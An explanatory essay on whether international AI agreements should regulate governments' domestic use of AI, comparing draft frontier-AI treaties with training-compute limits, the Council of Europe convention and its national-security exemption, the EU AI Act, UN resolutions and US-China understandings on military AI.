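# Should international AI agreements cover how states use AI at home?

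## What it means for an agreement to cover domestic uses

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between states about how they, and the companies under their authority, develop and use AI systems. A growing number of proposals would limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or the cross-border dangers it poses, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Few of these proposals cover domestic use, which is a state's use of AI on people within its own territory, such as when police use facial recognition to search camera footage or a ministry filters private messages. Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that even the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights makes an exception for national security.

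A narrow agreement limits frontier AI without setting rules on domestic use, while a broad agreement does both. People disagree about whether a narrow agreement can last and whether anyone has reason to believe in it, partly because they use the word "cover" for two separate demands, each with its own drawbacks. Some say an agreement covers what happens inside a country once foreign inspectors can enter its data centres. Others say it does so only if it forbids the government to spy on everyone.

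### Activity, actor, purpose and place

The scope of an agreement is what it binds: which activities, which actors, for which purposes and in which places.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule regulates an activity, the training of AI models, according to how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, the training takes. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and lets anyone train without approval below 10²². The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

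The same draft shows how an agreement can bind an actor. Each party promises not to conduct such training itself, which covers the state, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so, which covers companies. The article names no exception for armies or intelligence services.

Most security exceptions, or carve-outs, depend on a system's purpose. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that a supplier places on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act therefore covers a face-recognition system for shops, but not one that a company sells solely to an intelligence service for national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable carve-outs across its sample. It adds that governments often regulate the exempt field through unpublished instruments, so outsiders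 cannot tell whether any rules exist.

The location of data centres matters because computing power is easy to rent remotely. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips may still be able to use them in a third country's data centre. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict such access under US export rules. An international agreement that bound only the data centres on each party's own soil would leave the same gap, because a party could still use data centres abroad.

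Domestic use combines several of these dimensions: the actor is the state, the place is its own territory, and the purpose is policing, surveillance or the control of speech. An agreement can therefore fail to cover domestic use in several ways. It may regulate only training, not the use of finished models. It may exempt security agencies, or any use of AI for national security, regardless of who uses it. Or it may apply only to harm across borders.

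### Inspectors in the data centre

Domestic reach is an agreement's power to bind facilities inside a state or open them to inspection. It is easy to confuse with rules on domestic use because both concern what governments call their internal affairs.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover a great deal of domestic activity. Every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The parties would accept continuous verification at these facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. An American and a Chinese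 inspector would both have to be on site for any training run above 10²² FLOP and approve it in writing.

Suppose one of these inspectors finds that the chips are running an existing model to read the private messages of an entire province. Under the draft's article on chip use, verification is meant to catch prohibited activities such as large-scale training. Reading messages with an existing model is not one of them, so the inspector would have nothing to report. The inspectors might be able to limit such uses through their power over new training runs, since either may withhold approval and the article does not list the permissible grounds, but a state that already has a surveillance model needs no approval to use it.

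The reverse is also possible. Two governments could promise never to use AI for mass surveillance but admit no inspectors. Their agreement would include a rule on domestic use but have almost no reach inside either country.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines a third, similar-sounding notion, internal deployment, which is an AI company's use of its own models inside the company. Most current obligations begin when a company releases a system, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), although a model in internal use may already be able to modify the code of other AI systems and launch training runs. A treaty limit on training would cover those runs if they were large enough. But a company having its model write software is not a domestic use, because it is not a state acting on its population. It becomes one if the company lends the unreleased model to the police.

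### Stability, credibility and legitimacy

An agreement is stable if the parties keep complying as circumstances and relative power change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one way this could fail. In its scenario, the NATO states and China have capped the computing power used for training, and a state outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips to train at the cap. The signatories then risk losing their lead if they keep complying. Builders have finished a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, so Finke recommends that parties be able to withdraw at four months' notice.

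An agreement is credible if others have good reason to believe that a party will comply. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and infers that a great power would comply mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to its reputation. A violation can do that damage only if others can find out about it, so credibility depends heavily on verification.

Legitimacy is an agreement's claim to be accepted and supported by the parties' publics and by outsiders. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the highest body initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other governments might well obey such a body but still deny that it has any right to set their rules.

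An agreement can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two rival governments privately agree to stop training above some ceiling. Each fears losing control of the result, and the agreement is stable because that fear lasts for twenty years. But they allow no inspections, so each suspects the other throughout, and the agreement is not credible. Its claim to legitimacy is also weak, because neither government has consulted its own public or the countries that go without whatever the missing models might have offered. If the agreement had good inspectors but one side's fear faded, that side's compliance would be credible for this year and the next, but the agreement would not survive the first large shift in that side's favour. If instead every parliament in the world endorsed the ceiling after open debate, but had no means of checking it and no lasting interest in keeping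 it, the agreement would have legitimacy but little credibility or stability.

### One limit, four versions

A hypothetical agreement makes the choice of scope concrete. The United States and China agree on a ceiling for the computing power that anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train a single model, at home or on rented chips abroad. Nothing of the kind is close. The two governments' understandings of 2026 amount to a dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported, and an oral agreement to keep humans in military decisions; President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, quotes him. The ceiling could come in four versions:

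1. The limit alone, with the security agencies of both states exempt.
2. The limit, binding the security agencies too.
3. Version 2 plus a ban on AI mass surveillance, which applies to both governments.
4. Version 2 plus a separate agreement on rights, with its own text and its own procedures.

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the actors they bind. Version 2 reaches further into domestic activity, because someone must check the agencies' computers, but it is still narrow. The draft by Scher and colleagues resembles Version 2. At sensitive sites, it gives foreign inspectors less physical access and allows more automated checks. According to its commentary, the parties would still have to verify that military and intelligence data centres do no dangerous AI work, and unequal inspections could hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair.

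Version 3 is a larger step than it looks because it adds a new activity, the use of finished models. With the methods of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than use does. Inspectors can therefore fit a data centre with slow cables so that its chips can run a model but cannot train a large one. They cannot learn from this what the model is used for. To enforce a ban on mass surveillance, they would need to know whose data goes in and what the agency does with the output, which is some of the information states guard most closely. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor even the use of models for dangerous AI research. Much surveillance software would also run on clusters too small for the draft's inspections. The parties would also have to agree on a definition of mass surveillance that would bind the United States as well as China. Scher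 and colleagues note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

Version 4 may contain the same promises as version 3, or more of them, but a breach has a different effect. Under version 3, a government that spies on its population has broken the same treaty that limits training, and the other side may claim a right to suspend the limit in return. This is a form of linkage, which makes cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. Version 4 keeps the issues separate unless the parties choose to link them. A framework convention, which Villalobos and Maas recommend for AI, falls between versions 3 and 4. It begins with one treaty that has wide scope and general commitments, and later protocols fill in the details. They want strict obligations from the start only on matters where states already converge.

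### Four arguments for covering domestic use, and the case against

According to the argument from justice, a government that treats its own people unjustly serves its rulers' interests and little else. Such a government keeps an agreement only as a modus vivendi, a truce that holds while it serves each side's interests. Advances in AI will change those interests, so a limit on frontier AI agreed with an unjust state is unstable. The argument supports version 3 or 4 only with a further premise, that rules on domestic use would make an unjust state more just or at least keep it out of the agreement. Without this premise, the argument is a reason to choose partners carefully but gives little guidance on what the treaty should contain. It also applies to a democracy to the extent that the democracy is unjust.

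Openness makes a state's assurances more credible. Inspectors cannot look everywhere, so outsiders also depend on people inside the country who can speak, such as engineers, journalists and judges. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. If a state watches and punishes such people, others lose this source of information and have no good reason to believe the state's assurances. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related point about facilities: without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden AI projects. Its remedies, such as tracking chips and keeping data centres out of bunkers, would extend an agreement further into domestic matters but would not restrict surveillance. The openness argument supports a broad agreement only if inspection cannot replace the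 information that people would provide if they were free to speak.

The argument from side effects does not depend on a view about justice. Domestic surveillance and censorship use chips, data and skilled staff that could also be used to train frontier models. A government that comes to depend on these systems will expand them and shield them from foreigners. It can then hide a forbidden training run in the shielded data centres, which weakens the limit even if its text is perfect. The strength of this argument depends on how much computing power domestic uses need, and on whether version 2, which opens the agencies' data centres, already removes the danger.

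Two different arguments for covering domestic uses appeal to legitimacy. The first is that a state that signs an agreement with a repressive government, and keeps silent about what that government does with AI, shares some of the blame, especially if the agreement gives the government chips, standing or new powers. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their own scheme, such as central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, could serve authoritarian abuse, though they expect a race to superintelligence to carry a far greater risk of it. The second argument is a prediction that voters, legislatures and outside states will withdraw their support from an agreement that omits domestic uses, and that it will fail as a result. The first argument could hold even if this prediction is wrong, since signatories could share the blame for abuses under an agreement that keeps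 its support and works.

The case against covering domestic uses has two premises, one about whether states would join the agreement and one about whether they would keep to it. Each added demand makes states less likely to join. A government that would have signed version 2 may refuse version 3, and a limit achieves little without both leading states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Finke expects that even giving a council of experts a say over the treaty's ceiling would deter some signatories, who would see it as a limit on their sovereignty. A ban on surveillance would limit their sovereignty more. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be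 close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The other premise is that states have long kept agreements with governments they condemn. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty had no clause on how either government treated its citizens, and it held through decades of hostility. Someone who accepts both premises can still want rules on surveillance. Version 4 is then the natural choice, provided that a dispute over the rights agreement cannot end the limit on training.

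## The Council of Europe convention and its exemptions

The only binding treaty on the domestic use of AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. However, the articles let every party exempt the national-security work of its intelligence services.

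Unlike the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits training, the convention regulates the use of finished systems and does not cover most research. A state could therefore comply fully while training a model of any size.

### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3 first limits the convention's scope to activities in the "lifecycle" of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A program that plans routes for rubbish lorries would usually fall outside that scope, even if a city runs it.

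Paragraph 1(a) obliges each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a government cannot avoid the rules by hiring a company to do the work. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines a public authority as any public body at any level, including municipal bodies, and any private person who exercises official powers. The report is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

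All other private actors come under paragraph 1(b), which is much looser. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it can choose how. It may apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status list kept by the Dutch government, shows that parties' choices already differ. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. A bank that scores borrowers with AI would therefore be subject to the treaty's obligations in Norway, but to whatever measures the government considers appropriate in Ukraine.

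Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may still apply the rules to its security agencies. The paragraph includes the understanding that exempt activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this paragraph a "blanket exemption". That is partly fair, because the exemption applies whether a ministry, a spy agency, a contractor or anyone else carries out the activity. But it exempts an activity only to the extent that it relates to national security. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention still covers regular law enforcement, even when it deals with threats to public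 security, as long as national security is not at stake. The convention doesn't define national security or name anyone to decide what falls under it, so in practice each government will decide what counts, at least at first.

The proviso is weaker than it looks. Under the human rights treaties it refers to, a security measure that interferes with rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These are serious limits, but they bind the states that accepted those treaties with or without the proviso. The proviso requires less of a state that has accepted few such treaties, because it covers only "applicable" international law.

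Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with rights. The convention does not cover a laboratory training a face-recognition model on photographs, but it probably covers a trial of that model on passers-by. The drafters expected a system to comply in principle once its developer makes it available, including in how it was designed.

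Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the convention's scope. Unlike paragraph 2, it gives states no option to apply the convention and attaches no conditions to the exemption. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit. Other international law still governs military AI.

### What the convention requires where it applies

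Most of the obligations are general. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" that protect human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability in the use of AI. The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, and administrative guidance can also count as a measure. The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones.

The articles on remedies and risk are more concrete. Article 14 of the Council of Europe convention requires a party to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. Affected people must, where appropriate, receive enough information to contest a decision that relied heavily on such a system, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 16 requires a process for managing risk, which must continue for as long as the system is in use. The process must consider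 the severity and likelihood of harm and, where appropriate, the views of those affected. Where appropriate, it must also include testing before first use and after major changes.

Article 16 also requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on AI uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides which uses those are, and the convention itself bans none. A government that sees no problem in scanning every face in its capital would not breach this clause by allowing it, though it might breach others.

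Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must set up an independent and adequately resourced body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of member governments that discusses the treaty and may make recommendations about its meaning. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention provides for no foreign inspectors, so outsiders have almost no power to enforce its rules on domestic use. Parties must report only what they have done under paragraph 1 of Article 3, and they don't have to tell each other anything about exempt activities.

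### One camera network, two users

Suppose the police of a European city hire a company to match faces from street cameras against photographs of wanted robbers. The convention applies to both, because the police are a public authority, the company acts on their behalf, and catching robbers is regular law enforcement. Someone has to assess the risks to residents' rights and, where appropriate, test the system before it goes live. Anyone arrested after a false match must have a way to complain, and should be able to learn enough about the match to dispute it. An independent body oversees these safeguards.

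Two years later the national intelligence service takes over the cameras, the software and the contract, and uses them to follow suspected foreign agents. The cameras still record largely the same people, but the government may now treat the whole operation as exempt, including the company's part. The convention no longer requires a risk assessment or a route for complaints.

Human rights law still applies. If the state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a resident could argue in court that the surveillance has no legal basis or is out of proportion to the threat. But she would first have to find out about it. The duties to document the system and inform the people it affects might have helped her, but the exemption removes them.

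Whether the exemption applies depends on the purpose of the activity, whichever agency carries it out. If the intelligence service used the cameras to help solve an ordinary murder, the convention would cover that search. If the city police used them to follow protesters whom the interior minister had called a threat to national security, the government could claim the exemption. When the cameras are used for both purposes at once, the convention still covers the search for robbers.

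Article 33 also allows federal states to reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as their constitutional division of powers permits. Where a matter belongs to the constituent states, the central government may then only have to recommend the rules to them. The United States signed without such a reservation but could still make one when it ratifies, in which case the convention's rules might be only advisory for an American city's police.

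### How states bargained over depth and companies

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of where and how states negotiated it. The fullest account of those talks is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a report for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. It draws on documents, press coverage and only seven interviews from the summer of 2025, most of them with participants in the talks. Some of its most interesting claims rest on a single interview.

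The negotiators had to choose between precise, demanding rules and terms that many states could accept. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, chose broadly acceptable terms, as did many EU governments, including Germany and France. They gave up little by doing so, because the EU was writing its AI Act at the same time. Complying with the Act would satisfy the convention, and a vague treaty would not weaken the Act's rules. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility.

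Organisations such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, which campaign on digital rights, wanted explicit prohibitions and independent oversight. They feared the convention would be a list of principles with little force. Their position was weak because governments kept them out of the drafting group and kept its documents confidential, but they did win the requirement for impact assessments in Article 16. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, defended the general approach, arguing that effective rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that states with different legal systems could adopt them.

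One of the sharpest disputes was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The Commission favoured an opt-out model, in which the convention would cover companies unless a party chose to exempt them. American officials insisted on an opt-in model, which would leave companies out unless a party chose to include them. According to Hoxtell, they said this was the only way the United States could sign. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration's powers extended to federal agencies and their contractors but not to the wider private sector.

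The final text falls between the two models. Hoxtell describes it as a victory for opt-in, but paragraph 1(b) requires every party to address risks from private actors and to declare how it will do so. Civil society groups were not satisfied, because they believed that most of the danger to rights comes from how companies design and use AI, and that a treaty that let governments exempt companies would be largely symbolic.

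### The dispute over national security

The roles were reversed on national security, where American officials asked for a wider scope and the Commission resisted. Member states had already insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act because the EU's founding treaties leave it to national governments. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention either. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

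Hoxtell reports two reasons the United States wanted the convention to cover security agencies. The first was that, if the convention was to become a global standard, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves from it in the name of security. A government participant in the talks and a civil society representative both support this account. The second was that a government that disrespects human rights, such as China's, would be unable to join if joining meant accepting rules for its security agencies. Only the civil society representative gave this second reason, and no American official confirms it in the report. It is consistent with another interviewee's remark that the Biden administration saw the treaty as a tool in its contest with China.

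Civil society groups objected that the exemption could provide cover for rights violations. The negotiators replied that the Commission could not agree to something its member states had reserved for themselves, and they pointed to the proviso on international law, which civil society had helped to secure. This reply explains why the exemption exists but does not resolve the objection. The proviso only restates that human rights law applies to intelligence agencies. The groups also wanted the convention's own assessment and oversight procedures to apply to those agencies, but they did not secure this.

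### Scope as an admission test

If the civil society representative is right, American officials wanted to use the treaty's scope to keep some states out, as well as to regulate what states do. A government that relies on its security agencies to control its opponents would have to change its ways, stay out or sign in bad faith if the treaty bound those agencies. If the treaty exempted them, the government could sign, carry on as before and enjoy the reputation of a state that respects rights.

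Such a test works only if governments that sign in bad faith face serious consequences. Under this convention they would face few, because nobody inspects and each party reports on itself. A demanding clause does not deter a government from signing if it expects no consequences for breaking it. Whether rights treaties change what governments do is a separate empirical question.

Article 31 of the Council of Europe's convention also keeps states out more directly. A state that is not a member of the organisation and took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force, and every existing party must consent. This is stricter than Hoxtell's description of the convention as universally open to accession. China is in that position, so a single party could block it whatever Article 3 said about scope. Scope could do more to deter states that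 may sign without an invitation, namely the organisation's 46 members and the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, among them Israel, Mexico and Japan.

A test of this kind can also keep out states that nobody meant to exclude. If the Americans had held firm, a clause designed to expose repressive governments might well have first kept out the EU, whose negotiators had no authority to accept rules on national security. The EU's 27 member states are democracies whose courts already review surveillance. They resisted because they regard security as a national matter.

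A rights treaty can work with selective membership, because each party's compliance protects people under its own authority, whoever else joins. Norway's residents gain from Norwegian safeguards even if China never signs. But a frontier AI agreement that limits training works only if the leading states join, so adding rules on surveillance to keep one of them out would defeat its purpose.

### Signatures, one ratification and no treaty in force

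The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: twenty states and the EU. Signing indicates that a government intends to join, but only ratification, or an equivalent formal consent, binds it. Only the EU had taken that step. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

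The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it and more than three months have then passed. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on the date of that list, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union is to become a party to the convention, because EU law already covers largely the same ground. The three ratifications by Council of Europe members must therefore come from countries outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The decision leaves open the possibility of EU member states joining alongside the Union, but only if the Union fails to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. The parties will settle those voting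 rules after the convention has entered into force, so this option cannot supply the missing ratifications.

Negotiators accepted weaker terms to attract more countries, but this has so far brought few ratifications. The United States made flexible treatment of companies a condition of signing, obtained it, and signed on the opening day. One of Hoxtell's interviewees, a government participant in the talks, thought the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Every other party can still use the concession. Any agreement that weakens its terms to attract one important government risks the same result, because that government may change its mind and leave the weaker terms in place.

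The exemption for national security may last just as long. Once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties could recommend how to interpret it, and might eventually say how to distinguish policing from national security. The EU hopes to have 27 votes there, more than all the other current signatories combined if each had one. But the Council of the European Union has instructed the Commission not to discuss or take any position on national-security uses of AI at those meetings.

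## What other AI agreements and treaty drafts include and leave out

China cannot join the Council of Europe's convention without an invitation, but it has endorsed a blunter statement on surveillance than any in that treaty. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their conduct across many areas of life and treating them better or worse accordingly. The United States had left UNESCO three years earlier and took no part. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration has since announced that the country will leave again at the end of 2026.

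The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance in UNESCO's Recommendation has no exception for security agencies, but it also has no legal force. Members apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". It defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government with cameras on every street can call them crime prevention and still claim to agree with it. UNESCO says the text addresses only those ethical questions about AI that fall within the agency's mandate. The Recommendation covers every stage of a system's life, from research to retirement, and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

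### The UN's non-military limit

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it and China co-sponsored it. The resolution applies only to AI "in the non-military domain" and does not explain this limit. The Assembly has since taken up military AI in separate resolutions.

The resolution is limited to "non-military" AI, but this still covers most domestic uses, including those by police forces, censors, interior ministries and civilian intelligence services. On paper, its scope is wider than that of the Council of Europe convention, which lets each party exempt its national-security work. The resolution also calls on states to give up AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law".

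How much the resolution demands of a state depends on which human rights law that state has accepted. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. A Chinese official could therefore argue that a surveillance system complies with all the treaty law on privacy that binds China, and the resolution creates no body to rule on that argument.

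In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese draft resolution, with American support, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In August 2025 it created two institutions by consensus, again for non-military AI only. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who are to summarise research without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. Human rights are among the dialogue's topics, so a government could raise another government's surveillance there, but neither institution can make rules. Six months after they were created, the United States voted against appointing the panel's first members.

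### Summit declarations

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 had a narrower purpose at first. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They focused on the safety of frontier AI, reasoning that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature" and so call for cooperation. The declaration mentions human rights and privacy, but the signatories promised to work together on safety risks they share.

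By that reasoning, a government's use of AI on its own population is a poor subject for an international agreement, because most of the harm stays within the country. Human rights treaties rest on the opposite view, that how a state treats its people is a legitimate concern of other states even when the effects don't cross a border. The Bletchley signatories left open whether this view is right by choosing a subject that didn't require them to decide.

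The next two summits each produced a statement that either China or the United States did not sign. China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, it joined about sixty countries in a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which deals mainly with access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. All four texts are voluntary, and none sets rules for police or intelligence agencies.

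### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law, enforced through fines and courts, that bans specific domestic uses of AI. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI for social scoring, which it defines, to predict solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, or to build face-recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. A member state must pass a law before using these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

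Even so, the Act does not ban mass surveillance as such. Police may search recorded footage for a face, under stricter conditions. Security agencies may do any of these things if they use the system exclusively for national security, but the Act applies if they lend the system to the police. The preamble justifies the exemption by citing the same division of powers that limited the Commission in the Council of Europe talks. It also describes public international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

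The penalties also differ between companies and public authorities. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public authorities, so a police force might pay nothing. The European Commission could still take the state to the EU's Court of Justice.

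The EU AI Act also covers frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that the Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. The Act does not forbid anyone to train them. It is close to a broad agreement among 27 states, since it covers both frontier models and domestic use. Those states already shared a court and a legislature, yet they still exempted their intelligence services. Two rival states with no common court would start negotiations from a much weaker position.

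### What the United States and China have agreed about military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. Its measures concern armed forces, which should review new systems for legality, train the people who use them and be able to switch the systems off. An early version included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

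A year later, the United States and China reached their first understanding on military AI, which concerned the same point. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covers only that decision and has no provision for checking compliance.

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 cover a wider subject but commit them to even less. Such a channel lets either government warn or question the other when an AI system causes trouble. Neither government has to limit anything it does, at home or abroad.

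Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so its scope depends on Bessent's words, which vary. The Straits Times quotes him referring first to human involvement in "any military decisions", then only in "major military actions", and finally saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule for every military decision would cover the choice of each target, while the last version would let a commander order an operation and leave the rest to machines.

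*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

Bessent said the two sides could agree on this subject because it had "nothing to do with competition", meaning the contest for the lead in AI, which he expected to continue unchanged. A cap on training would directly affect that contest, so the Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence that the two sides could agree to one.

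The accounts of the meeting give no sign that either side raised domestic use. Bessent spoke of military decisions and, separately, of restrictions on chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions surveillance, policing or censorship, or describes a session of the dialogue announced in September. Someone may have raised these matters in private, but the understanding as Bessent described it would do little to protect people from their own governments. It would allow a government to send soldiers with AI-guided drones against a crowd of protesters, as long as an officer gave the order to begin.

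### Drafts that limit training

Unofficial drafts can be more ambitious because no one has to sign them. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues include mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the large-scale dangers of AI. They rank these below losing control of a superintelligence, because humanity could probably survive them.

They give no direct reason for leaving surveillance out of the treaty's articles, but two of their arguments are relevant. They argue that a halt in development would also reduce other risks, including misuse and the concentration of power. They also argue that controlling what finished models do would require "more invasive measures" than controlling training, and they want to make such controls unnecessary by stopping dangerous models before anyone builds them. Both arguments concern models that do not yet exist, so neither addresses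 the ones governments already have.

Under the draft, an interior ministry could adapt an existing model to read intercepted messages in a regional dialect without seeking approval. It could do this with sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen such chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the most training that requires no approval. The ministry could then run the adapted model for as long as it liked. Inspectors would become involved only if the adaptation required more training, and the draft bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP.

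The research rules have a similar gap. The draft permits and even encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities. Its examples, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, are benign, but the same rules would allow research on better facial recognition.

One article does regulate how a state treats people at home. Parties may not dismiss, imprison or restrict the movement of anyone who reports a violation of the agreement in good faith, and they must offer such people and their families asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower is also a violation. This would protect an engineer who reveals a hidden training run, but not one who reveals that the same agency reads everyone's messages. Scher and colleagues included the article because the treaty relies on informants. It is still a useful precedent because it shows that an otherwise narrow agreement can contain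 a rule on domestic conduct when enforcement depends on it.

Scher and colleagues also leave some room for wider commitments. They suggest that world leaders might insist on progress against the concentration of power before lifting the limits on training. In their sketch of the steps towards a treaty, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration to avoid AI "for certain prohibited purposes", which they do not name. They also expect that in practice the provisions of their single text would be split among several agreements.

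Which states could later widen a treaty's scope depends on who governs it. The draft by Scher and colleagues creates a council of two, the United States and China, and either could veto a rule on surveillance. An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on superintelligence, sets the same limits on training but has a council of fifteen. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and most decisions need only a majority. A government that feared foreign interference in its policing would have good reason to prefer the two-member council.

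Scholefield and colleagues find that most proposals regulate the development of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build models. All of these thresholds measure the computation that went into a model, regardless of how its owner intends to use it.

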